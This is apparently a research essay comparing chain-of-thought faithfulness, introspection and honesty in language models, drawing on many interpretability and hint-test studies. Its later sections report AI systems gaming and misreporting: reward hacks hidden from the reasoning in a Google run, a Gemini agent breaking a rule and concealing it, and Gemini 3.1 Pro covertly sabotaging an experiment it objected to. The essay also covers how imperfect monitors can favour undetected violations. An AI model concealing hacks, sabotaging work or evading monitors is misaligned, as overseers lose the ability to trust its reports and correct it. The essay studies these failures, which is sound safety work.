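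### Where the comparison with models holds

A model's account of how it reached an earlier answer is much like a Level 3 report given afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up stored results, and it wrote no intermediate steps. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that a person who added this way would have little to report. Much like the boy at the wheel of fortune, Haiku could do the task but described its method wrongly when the researchers asked.

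The theory also predicts that the wording of a question will matter. A person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" gives weaker evidence than one who mentions X unprompted, because people can easily say yes without remembering anything.

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small preregistered study, found that the wording of the instructions had a large effect on what two Claude models reported. The models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a misleading figure that was about three times too high or too low. When told to list anything in the prompt that *could* bias the estimate, the models named the misleading figure almost 100% of the time, whether or not it had affected their estimates. When told to list only things that *actually changed* the estimate, they named the figure 8.9% of the time if they wrote the list before the estimate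 and 5.0% if they wrote it afterwards.

With the stricter wording, the models' reports were somewhat related to their behaviour. The models named the misleading figure in 41.7% of the 24 trials in which their estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 4.5% of the other 336. This is weak evidence of introspection, because a model can compare its written estimate with the misleading figure as easily as a reader can. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question where the figure had a clear effect in ordinary trials, the model's typical estimate equalled the misleading figure.

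Asking for a report also seems to have changed the estimates, as Ericsson and Simon would expect at Level 3. When the prompt didn't ask for a list of possible biases, the misleading figure moved estimates by 10.4% on average. When it did, the average shift was 5.4% if the list came first and 3.5% if the estimate came first. The list cannot have affected an estimate written before it, so the request alone was apparently enough to reduce the shift.

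### Where the comparison fails

Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because it changes a person's thoughts so little. The thoughts would have been much the same in silence, and the words are a by-product. The best reason to trust a chain of thought is nearly the opposite, that the model could not have reached its answer without the text. A person can keep thinking without talking, but writing is the model's only way of returning a result to its lower layers. A chain of thought is therefore more like working a problem out on paper than thinking aloud.

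Words produced as a by-product of thinking can still report on it. When someone thinks aloud, a listener can use their words as evidence of what they are attending to, but the evidence is good only if the words match it. Written working can help the writer solve a problem even if it is a poor record of everything else they are thinking.

Human memory also differs from a transformer's. Ericsson and Simon put the capacity of short-term memory at around four items, and new items displace old ones, so a delay of a minute can ruin a person's report. The results in a transformer's cache don't fade. When a model misdescribes something it did a hundred tokens ago, a better explanation than forgetting is that it never learned to use those results to answer such questions. That would fit the small effect of timing in *The Self-Report Inversion*.

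It is also harder to tell from style whether a model is working something out or explaining it, because models often reason in full sentences, while people thinking aloud speak in fragments. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to look at training instead. When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes, which makes it more like an explanation for an audience. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer, so training shapes the chain of thought mainly by how useful it is for reaching that answer. But the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write pleasing answers may also affect how it reasons.

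### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in writing. It may have a propensity to do so from training, or writing may be a necessity because the model can't do the task otherwise. The propensity can disappear, for example if developers penalise long reasoning, but the necessity comes from the transformer architecture, which limits how many successive steps a model can take without writing.

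When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the text has to carry information the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. A model could in principle use words with private meanings, but it learned to write by predicting human text, so it tends to use words much as people do.

The necessity argument would apply equally to a transformer that cannot introspect. A model that must write down 315 to finish a multiplication has to get the 315 right, or its answer will be wrong. No similar argument applies to self-reports, because a hard task doesn't require a model to say truthfully how it feels or why it chose a method.

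*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the argument with a measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest series of simple arithmetic operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for instance, takes three steps, because four parallel additions leave four numbers, two more leave two, and one more gives the total.

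By one calculation, Google's Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* serial operations without writing out its reasoning, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. That is 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt gives the model hardly any more room for unwritten serial reasoning. The model gains more room for serial reasoning by writing a token and continuing from it. The figure counts single additions and multiplications, so it can't be converted into a number of thoughts. It is also an upper limit, and the model may use fewer operations.

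The argument would be weaker for a network that passes a hidden state from each token to the next, because the bound would then grow in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years, but that designs which feed rich hidden states back into the model could increase it greatly.

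The question became urgent in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", meaning that it runs some layers more than once before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. If so, the necessity argument still applies to Astra, although *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning. A model might also learn to do more with the same depth.

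One reason to separate chain-of-thought faithfulness from introspective accuracy is that a change in architecture could affect them differently. If a developer removed a model's need to reason in text, its answers might stop depending on its chain of thought, while its ability to describe its own states could improve, worsen or stay the same.

Even where the argument holds, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down the harmless part of a plan and keep the incriminating part in its activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think acts that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

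### Changing a step and making the model continue

If models depend on their written reasoning because they need it, they should depend on it more when a task is hard for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu tested this on 7,691 questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

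| Question set | Accuracy before any change | Changed steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the changes to GSM8K were numerical and the others were verbal. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations and found that the task mattered far more than the type of change. Verbal changes to GSM8K led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, while numerical changes to a set of harder arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Larger numerical changes had about the same effect as small ones.

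The exact rates are less certain. Two people who checked a random sample judged that 24% of the changes on BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three question sets stayed the same. The arithmetic result should be more reliable, since a whole-number answer is easy to mark.

Working memory probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". Recalling a fact doesn't usually take a long calculation. A model that doesn't know the fact may accept a false statement in its own reasoning. The hard arithmetic problems are much better evidence that a model uses text to store results it needs.

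Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern as Gemma. A small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's output, was much harder to mislead, with rates between 2.7% and 16.8%. Its rates also rose as its accuracy fell, since it was less accurate on GSM8K than on MMLU and followed errors more often on GSM8K. Jia and Mu describe its results as breaking the pattern because its rate was lower on MMLU. The difference between models was larger, even at similar accuracy. Llama got 40.8% of MMLU questions right and followed 62.8% of the changes, while the reasoning model got 38.5% right on GSM8K and followed 5.1%.

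A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reasoning model ignores its text. If the model writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and continues from the corrected number, it is still using what it has written. Jia and Mu counted corrections separately from silent bypasses, but the split depended heavily on the instructions they gave the automatic judge.

Their experiment tests how the text affects the answer, and they say it doesn't test whether the text reflects the computation that produced it.

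### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the text of a chain of thought with the model's activations as the reasoning went along. They used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final answer from part of its chain of thought in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer from the activations so far.
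- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and said which answer it had settled on, if any.

If the first two methods give the right prediction long before the reader can, the reasoning counts as "performative". *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, adds that "performative" does not imply that the model is deceiving anyone.

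The score measures how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed over the course of the reasoning, and a score near zero means that they rose together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on hard questions, its reasoning tracked its activations less closely than R1's did.

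A probe can find information that a model never uses, but two other results suggest these models did use what the probe found. When interrupted early, they often gave the same final answer. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text apparently wasn't needed to reach the answer.

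Smaller versions of R1 had a smaller gap between the probe and the reader on the same MMLU questions, especially early in their reasoning. As in Jia and Mu's experiment, the important factor seems to be how hard the question is for the particular model.

Some of the early text can be true despite the gap. The reader could answer "N/A" until the model indicated an answer, and a model can correctly discuss option A before saying that it prefers B. The text becomes inaccurate when it describes the model as undecided. In one example, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times.

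In another example, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

### Four cases

If faithfulness and introspective accuracy are different properties, each should sometimes occur without the other. In the table, "faithful" means that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

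| Case | Example | Dependence on written reasoning | Accuracy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful without introspection | Llama 3.1 8B on hard arithmetic | High: about 78% of changed numbers led to a wrong answer | No sign of it: little better than guessing when asked to sort sentences by its own activations |
| Introspective without a chain of thought | Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen model, which stated how it weighted the features of a product | None: it wrote no reasoning | Fairly high: a correlation of 0.83 between its reports and its choices |
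| Both | DeepSeek R1 on the Python question | Probable: it changed its answer after working through the syntax | Good: the written change of mind matched the probe |
| Neither | DeepSeek R1 on "New World Order" | Low: the answer hardly changed from the start | Poor: it said it still needed to recall the term |

The top two rows matter most, because a single property could easily be present in one example and absent in another. The Llama row combines two studies. Jia and Mu measured Llama's dependence on written numbers, and Singh and colleagues gave it the sorting test after removing clues in the sentences' wording. Failing one test doesn't prove that Llama can't introspect at all, but the combination of results is what the written-sums argument predicts. Following a written calculation doesn't seem to require the ability to sort sentences by one's activations.

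The Qwen row is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not show that any particular report was grounded. The example also shows only that accurate reports don't require written reasoning, since a model that writes no chain of thought hasn't written an unfaithful one.

A better example would be a model that ignores its written reasoning and reports that it did. Jia and Mu's experiment could supply one if a researcher also asked Gemma, after it ignored a changed step and still got the right answer, whether that step had affected its answer. If Gemma reliably answered "no" in these cases and "yes" when it had followed the error, it would be accurately reporting on an unfaithful chain of thought. The researcher would need to hide the changed step, though, or Gemma could compare it with the answer as any reader could.

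The two R1 examples come from traces the researchers chose as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. In the Python example, nobody tested whether the written realisation caused the answer to change or only recorded the change.

### Reasons inside the reasoning

Chains of thought often contain statements about the model's own reasons or state, such as "I need to recall the term" or "the professor suggests A, so I will go with A". These statements are self-reports, but they are also part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. Researchers test whether the answer relies on such a statement by changing the statement, and test whether the statement is grounded in the model's state by changing that state.

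A model's answer can depend on a self-report that was false when the model wrote it. Suppose a model writes "I am unsure about this step" out of habit, when nothing in its activations corresponds to doubt. The sentence may still lead the model to check the step, find a mistake and change its answer.

Some statements can also make themselves true. If a model writes "I will go with A" before it has settled on an answer, those words may lead it to choose A. The answer will then match the statement, but this is more like following a plan than introspecting. A statement about the past, such as "I first leaned towards B", can't become true this way.

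Ericsson and Simon expected people to remark more on the process when a task is highly practised, because there are few intermediate results to mention. R1's remark about needing to recall a term fits that description. But R1's expressions of doubt and discovery are generally not just filler. Boppana and colleagues counted the moments on MMLU when R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation. In some chains of thought, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, which suggests that the model had already settled on its answer. These moments occurred about once every 50 steps there, less than half as often as in the other chains of thought (0.020 versus 0.045 per step).

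Boppana and colleagues also looked at whether these remarks came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in other stretches of text, as expected if the remark reports a change that has already happened. In GPT-OSS, the remarks tended to come before the shift, as expected if writing "wait" helped cause the change. But the patterns varied between question sets and changed substantially when the researchers used a different number of steps or a different threshold for a shift, so it isn't yet clear whether either model's remarks mostly report its changes of mind or help cause them.

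## When a model has the information and leaves it out

When DeepSeek R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, its activations already pointed to one of the four options. Perhaps the part of the network that wrote the sentence couldn't use that information, or perhaps it could and R1 wrote the sentence anyway.

A model's statement about itself can be wrong or missing for at least three reasons. The fact may never reach the computation that writes the text, which is probably why Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the one when it had added two numbers another way. The model may represent the fact in a usable form, but a later step keeps it out of the text. Or training may have rewarded the model for leaving such facts out. The second and third reasons can overlap, because training that rewards an omission may create the step that blocks the fact.

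Finding a fact in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can use it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) altered one of five positions in a text by concept injection and asked the model which one. They read its provisional answer at each layer with the "logit lens", which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities the way the model normally does after its last layer. After an injection at layer 2, the provisional answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, barely better than guessing, and 72% of the time by layer 20. When the injection was at layer 20, the model failed to identify the position, because the layers that would have turned the injection into an answer had already run. An outsider might well detect a late injection in the activations, but the model can't report it.

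A better test of whether a model has access to a fact is to change something that reveals nothing about the fact, such as the wording of the question. If the model then states the fact, it must already have had that information.

### A denial that depends on the prompt

Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did roughly this in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected one, so any remaining trace of the concept had to come from the key-value cache. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who saw only the replies would conclude that the model had no access to the injected concept.

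The researchers then added a short document explaining how a transformer can use its cached results, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The added text was the same in both conditions, so the model couldn't have learned from it whether there had been an injection, and must have had that information even without the added text.

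The researchers injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers and used the logit lens to see where the information got lost. A difference between injected and normal runs appeared at about layer 48 and was largest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" in injected runs approached 100%. The difference then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This drop looks like suppression, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of the document, because the last layers of a network also do ordinary work on its output and a reading from layer 60 is not an answer that the model was about to give.

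Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop but test none of them. Human feedback during training may have penalised the model for claiming unusual abilities. The model's pretraining data may contain few examples of AI systems that introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

Other results don't fit the idea that the model needs only a good argument. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model's accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text as long as the informative document. Accuracy here is the average of the rates for injected and normal runs, so guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy on the original question from 75.2% to 37.9%. Some of Qwen's yes answers may not be about the injection, because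 an injection also changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

### Where the default "no" comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the blocking step in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B and traced the model's answers through features like those in the addition study. They found two groups of features. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond to a particular kind of disturbance and become more active as an injection gets stronger. "Gates" sit in later layers and push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

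To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during injected runs, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no such effect. Gemma seems to report an injection when there is enough evidence to switch off its default denial. When it misses one, the evidence is often present but too weak to suppress the gates.

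The default denial comes from post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Gemma also has a "refusal direction", a pattern in its activations associated with declining requests, and the researchers tested the model without it.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims an injection when there is one | Claims an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% |
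| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The bottom two rows suggest that refusal training also suppresses true reports. Further training on examples in which an assistant affirms having thoughts also raised detection. But removing the refusal direction left the gates in place, so at least two separate mechanisms suppress Gemma's reports.

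The top row complicates the idea that training taught the model to hide something. Before post-training, Gemma claimed an injection about as often without one as with one, so there were no reliable reports for training to suppress. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage that changed this in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. After the stage that teaches a model to imitate good replies, OLMo still claimed an injection more often without one than with one. Its reports became reliable only after direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one. OLMo then consistently denied an injection when there was none, which made its claims of an injection informative. The comparison between replies mattered, because training the model to imitate only the better ones didn't work. The subject matter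 of the replies made little difference.

The researchers also trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every prompt. This raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts that the training had not included, with no false positives. The vector is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, so it can't provide information about the injection. Gemma must get that information from its own activations, and the vector makes it more likely to report it.

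### Knowing where but answering "none"

The September 2026 paper *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* is the clearest example of a model having information that it doesn't report. The researchers altered one of ten candidate words, or none, and had three smaller models name the altered word or answer "none". For concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, the models named the right word in 44% to 66% of trials with an altered word, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words.

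In each model, the gate (which affects whether the model reports a change) consisted of 32 attention heads, and the router (which affects where it reports the change) consisted of one or two later heads. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. When the researchers gave the gate heads their normal outputs but left the router heads with the location of the alteration, the models answered "none" much more often than in ordinary injected runs, even though the location was available inside the network.

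The same study compared concepts the models located well with concepts they located badly. The well-located concepts changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.22. The two groups differed more in how well the heads' attention patterns lined up with the change. An unreported disturbance can therefore be nearly as big as a reported one.

These gates may differ from those in Gemma 3 27B, despite the shared name. Macar and colleagues found the Gemma gates in the layers that process each position separately, and disabling whole attention layers made little difference to detection. The models and tasks differed, so both accounts could be right, but that would mean even closely related studies of introspection had found different mechanisms.

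### Hints that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

In the hint test, a model always has access to the hint, because the hint is in the prompt, but it may not have access to the fact that the hint changed its answer. Reasoning models make it possible to check, because they keep the chain of thought separate from the final response. If a model writes in its chain of thought that the hint determined its answer, and then doesn't mention the hint in its final response, missing access can't be the reason for the omission.

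In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the two texts using the 12 open-weight models and the questions from his earlier hint test. The models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking doesn't mention the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In its thinking on one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the correct answer was A, noted that the supposed answer key listed C, and chose C, but its whole answer was "C".

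That answer leaves out the hint along with everything else. Young found that bare letters like this account for most of the cases in the models with the highest rates. GPT-OSS 120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, which is less remarkable if it rarely explained anything. The method is also more likely to find a mention in the longer text. Young counted a mention whenever a keyword appeared, including common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and a chain of thought of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain one. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models conceal a hint.

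Short answers probably don't explain every omission, though. The thinking mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 72.2% of cases where the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, 62.7% where it came from unauthorised access, and just 38.7% where it came from a professor. If brevity were the only cause, these rates should be closer together (although the mix of models also differed between hints). Some answers also replaced the hint with something false. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek R1's thinking found support for option B. Its answer then argued for the hinted option, D, with an explanation about dilute urine that appears nowhere in the thinking. This is much like Haiku's story about carrying the one, except that R1 had a record of its actual deliberation a few lines above, and nothing suggests that Haiku did.

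In these cases, the chain of thought disclosed the hint and only the answer failed to. The disclosure failures are the 11.8% of cases in which neither text mentioned the hint, and for those the study can't show whether the model lacked access to the information or left it out.

Young suggests, but does not test, that training on correct answers taught models to leave out the hint where mentioning it might look suspicious. Such training can't fully explain the omission, because a reward based only on the chosen option doesn't depend on how suspicious the explanation looks. Training that rewards polished, helpful replies would be a more likely cause.

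### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

A training run at Google provides more direct evidence that training can cause omissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

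Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% rise applies to their number. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. The number of mentioned hacks would have fallen slightly, and the whole increase would have come from unmentioned hacks, which would have risen from about 11 to 46.

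In another comparable Google run, the process that set the rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results alongside a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on the benchmark than any current model.

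Even here, the model may not always have had the fact and withheld it. A penalty on mentions could teach the model to plan a hack and keep the plan out of the text. It could also favour hacks that involve no explicit plan, which would leave the model less to mention. Training would then have changed the problem from omitting information to lacking access to it. The published figures can't distinguish these possibilities because they are based on counts of words and solutions, not on activations.

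A case from another company suggests that a model can keep a plan without writing it down. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts a passage from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A tool that translates activations into words produced phrases about what the grader was likely to check, but the model's chain of thought didn't mention this. The account is secondhand, and such a tool can produce plausible phrases that the model never used, but Google's run lacks even this kind of evidence.

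Training pressures other than penalties on the reasoning may also matter. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 10 points, and the agent succeeds half the time if it obeys the rule and always if it breaks it. If the monitor catches one violation in five and the penalty is 10 points, obeying earns 5 points on average and breaking the rule earns 8. Training then favours violations, and Baum argues that it can also favour reasoning that excuses them, even if nobody scores the reasoning. This argument is theoretical. In Google's comparison run, which had no direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking didn't decline, so any indirect pressure there was too weak to reduce them.

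### Similar outcomes, probably different mechanisms

All three causes can plausibly occur in both self-reports and chains of thought. Missing access explains the failed late injections, and it may explain why a model that leans towards "No" never mentions this in its chain of thought. A usable fact can fail to reach a self-report, as in Qwen, or appear in the thinking but not in the answer. Training has suppressed both reports of injections and mentions of hacks.

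Even so, the mechanisms probably differ. Many of Gemma's gates are active on words in or just before negative replies to questions. A model that leaves a professor's hint out of its reasoning isn't answering a question about the hint, so it is hard to see what such a gate would do. The training pressures also differ. Gemma learned to give a general denial whether or not it had anything to report, while the model in Google's run lost reward for mentioning particular things it was doing.

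The two omissions could still share a mechanism. Researchers could test this in Gemma 3 27B, where they already know how to weaken the denial, by running the hint test with and without the refusal direction. If removing that direction raised the disclosure of hints as much as it raises the detection of injections, the two omissions would have a common cause. More likely, removing it would matter only when researchers asked Gemma directly whether the hint had affected its answer.

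### Honesty as a third property

Honesty is separate from faithfulness and introspective accuracy, which both concern how a model's words relate to what happened inside it. Whether a model is honest depends on how its words relate to what it has grounds to believe, and on whether it says something false or withholds something in order to mislead.

A model can be wrong about its own reasoning without being dishonest. Haiku's account of how it added the numbers was false, but there is no sign that it had a more accurate one available. So the account is no more a lie than a person's mistaken explanation of how they balance on a bicycle.

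A model can also disclose its reasoning in its chain of thought and still give a dishonest answer. The post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In a very revealing chain of thought, the model recognised that a rule applied and that refusing would comply with it. It broke the rule anyway, reasoned about concealing this, and hid it from the user.

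In a test by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in an AI lab, objected to an experiment. It secretly replaced the vectors that the experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear to succeed, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. According to Cyber Magazine (2026), the model interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11. It later wrote that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". Nobody has checked whether this self-report about its motive is accurate. But the model didn't need introspection to know about the zeros, because the change was in the record of its actions.

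Qwen's denial of an injection is harder to classify. Its answer contradicted information in the network, as a lie would, but lying also requires an intent to mislead, and the filler text is evidence against one. Meaningless text gives a model no reason to be more honest, yet it improved Qwen's reports on the vague question. A poor connection between the information and the answer seems a better explanation than a decision to conceal.

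The silent hacks in Google's run fall somewhere in between. Leaving a hack out of the chain of thought is not in itself a lie, since people also leave things out of rough notes. It becomes a lie if the model then presents the result as a proper solution. The published figures don't cover what the model told anyone about its work, so they can't show whether it did.

Direct questions were enough to get the truth about the zeros from Gemini, but they would not get the truth about the addition from Haiku, even if it answered honestly.

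## Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider can

Suppose Haiku had said that it estimated the sum of 36 + 59 by one route and found the last digit by another. The explanation would have been right, but anyone who had read Anthropic's study could have given it. So an accurate explanation may be only a good guess that an outsider might make just as well.

### Observers who had seen nothing

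Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before anyone studied it in language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it mattered.

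When researchers described experiments to observers who had not taken part, the observers' guesses about what would influence people closely resembled what participants had reported about themselves, including the mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using shared ideas to judge how plausible each factor was as a cause. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that this party wasn't full of people he disliked.

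If that is right, people should explain themselves correctly when the real cause is plausible, and observers should do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, judged her on four points, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, read a short description of each detail and estimated how it would affect them.

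| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Her sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Her flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what had affected their judgement of her intelligence. But the observers were accurate too, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation.

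The experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five details, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.98 is meaningless. Each participant also saw only one version of the file, so the researchers had to compare group averages and couldn't measure how a detail had affected any one person. Someone who minded the spilled coffee unusually much might have known it, but the averages wouldn't show this.

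*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply, raised the more basic objection that similarity between observers' and participants' answers is a confounded test of access, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Someone may know they are hungry because they feel it, while a friend infers it from the lunch they skipped. This is a good reason not to treat a match as proof that people lack access, but it doesn't make the participants' reports evidence that they have it.

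### The margin between a model and an outsider

Language models suit this test better than people do. Researchers can run the same model with and without a given factor as often as they like, so they can measure the factor's effect on that particular model. They can also train an outsider, usually another language model, on exactly the same examples. The result is a margin:

margin = the model's accuracy about itself − the outsider's accuracy about the model

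Suppose a model and an outsider each answer 100 questions about whether a hint changed the model's answer. Both are right on 70 questions, only the model is right on 10, only the outsider is right on 6, and both are wrong on 14. The model is 80% accurate and the outsider is 76% accurate, a margin of 4 percentage points. But the margin depends on the 16 questions that only one of them got right, and a split of 10 to 6 could easily be luck. The margin's standard error is about 4 points, as large as the margin. With 2,500 questions and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.8 points and the margin would be clearly above zero.

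The margin is the model's accuracy about itself minus the outsider's. A model that is right 95% of the time has a margin of zero if the outsider is too. If another model is right only half the time and the outsider 30%, the margin is 20 points. The second model's explanations are much less useful, but they are better evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that the model can use and an outside observer cannot.

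Much depends on who the outsider is. Song and colleagues don't count it as introspection when a person reads a thermometer and correctly says whether they have a fever, because anyone else could read the same thermometer. Their standard compares the model only with outsiders who use no more computation than it does. Without that limit, an outsider with the model's activations and unlimited time could probably work out anything the model might report.

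They applied this standard to sampling temperature, the setting that Comșa and Shanahan's model had estimated correctly. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one.

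Song and colleagues then had each model judge sentences by the other models. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes this as evidence that the reports rest on surface cues that anyone can use. That seems right for temperature, but temperature is unusually hard to introspect on. The software applies it after the model's last layer, so a model could detect it only indirectly, for example from words in the text that it had rated as unlikely. The result is little evidence about states that the activations carry.

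### Models that predict their own replies

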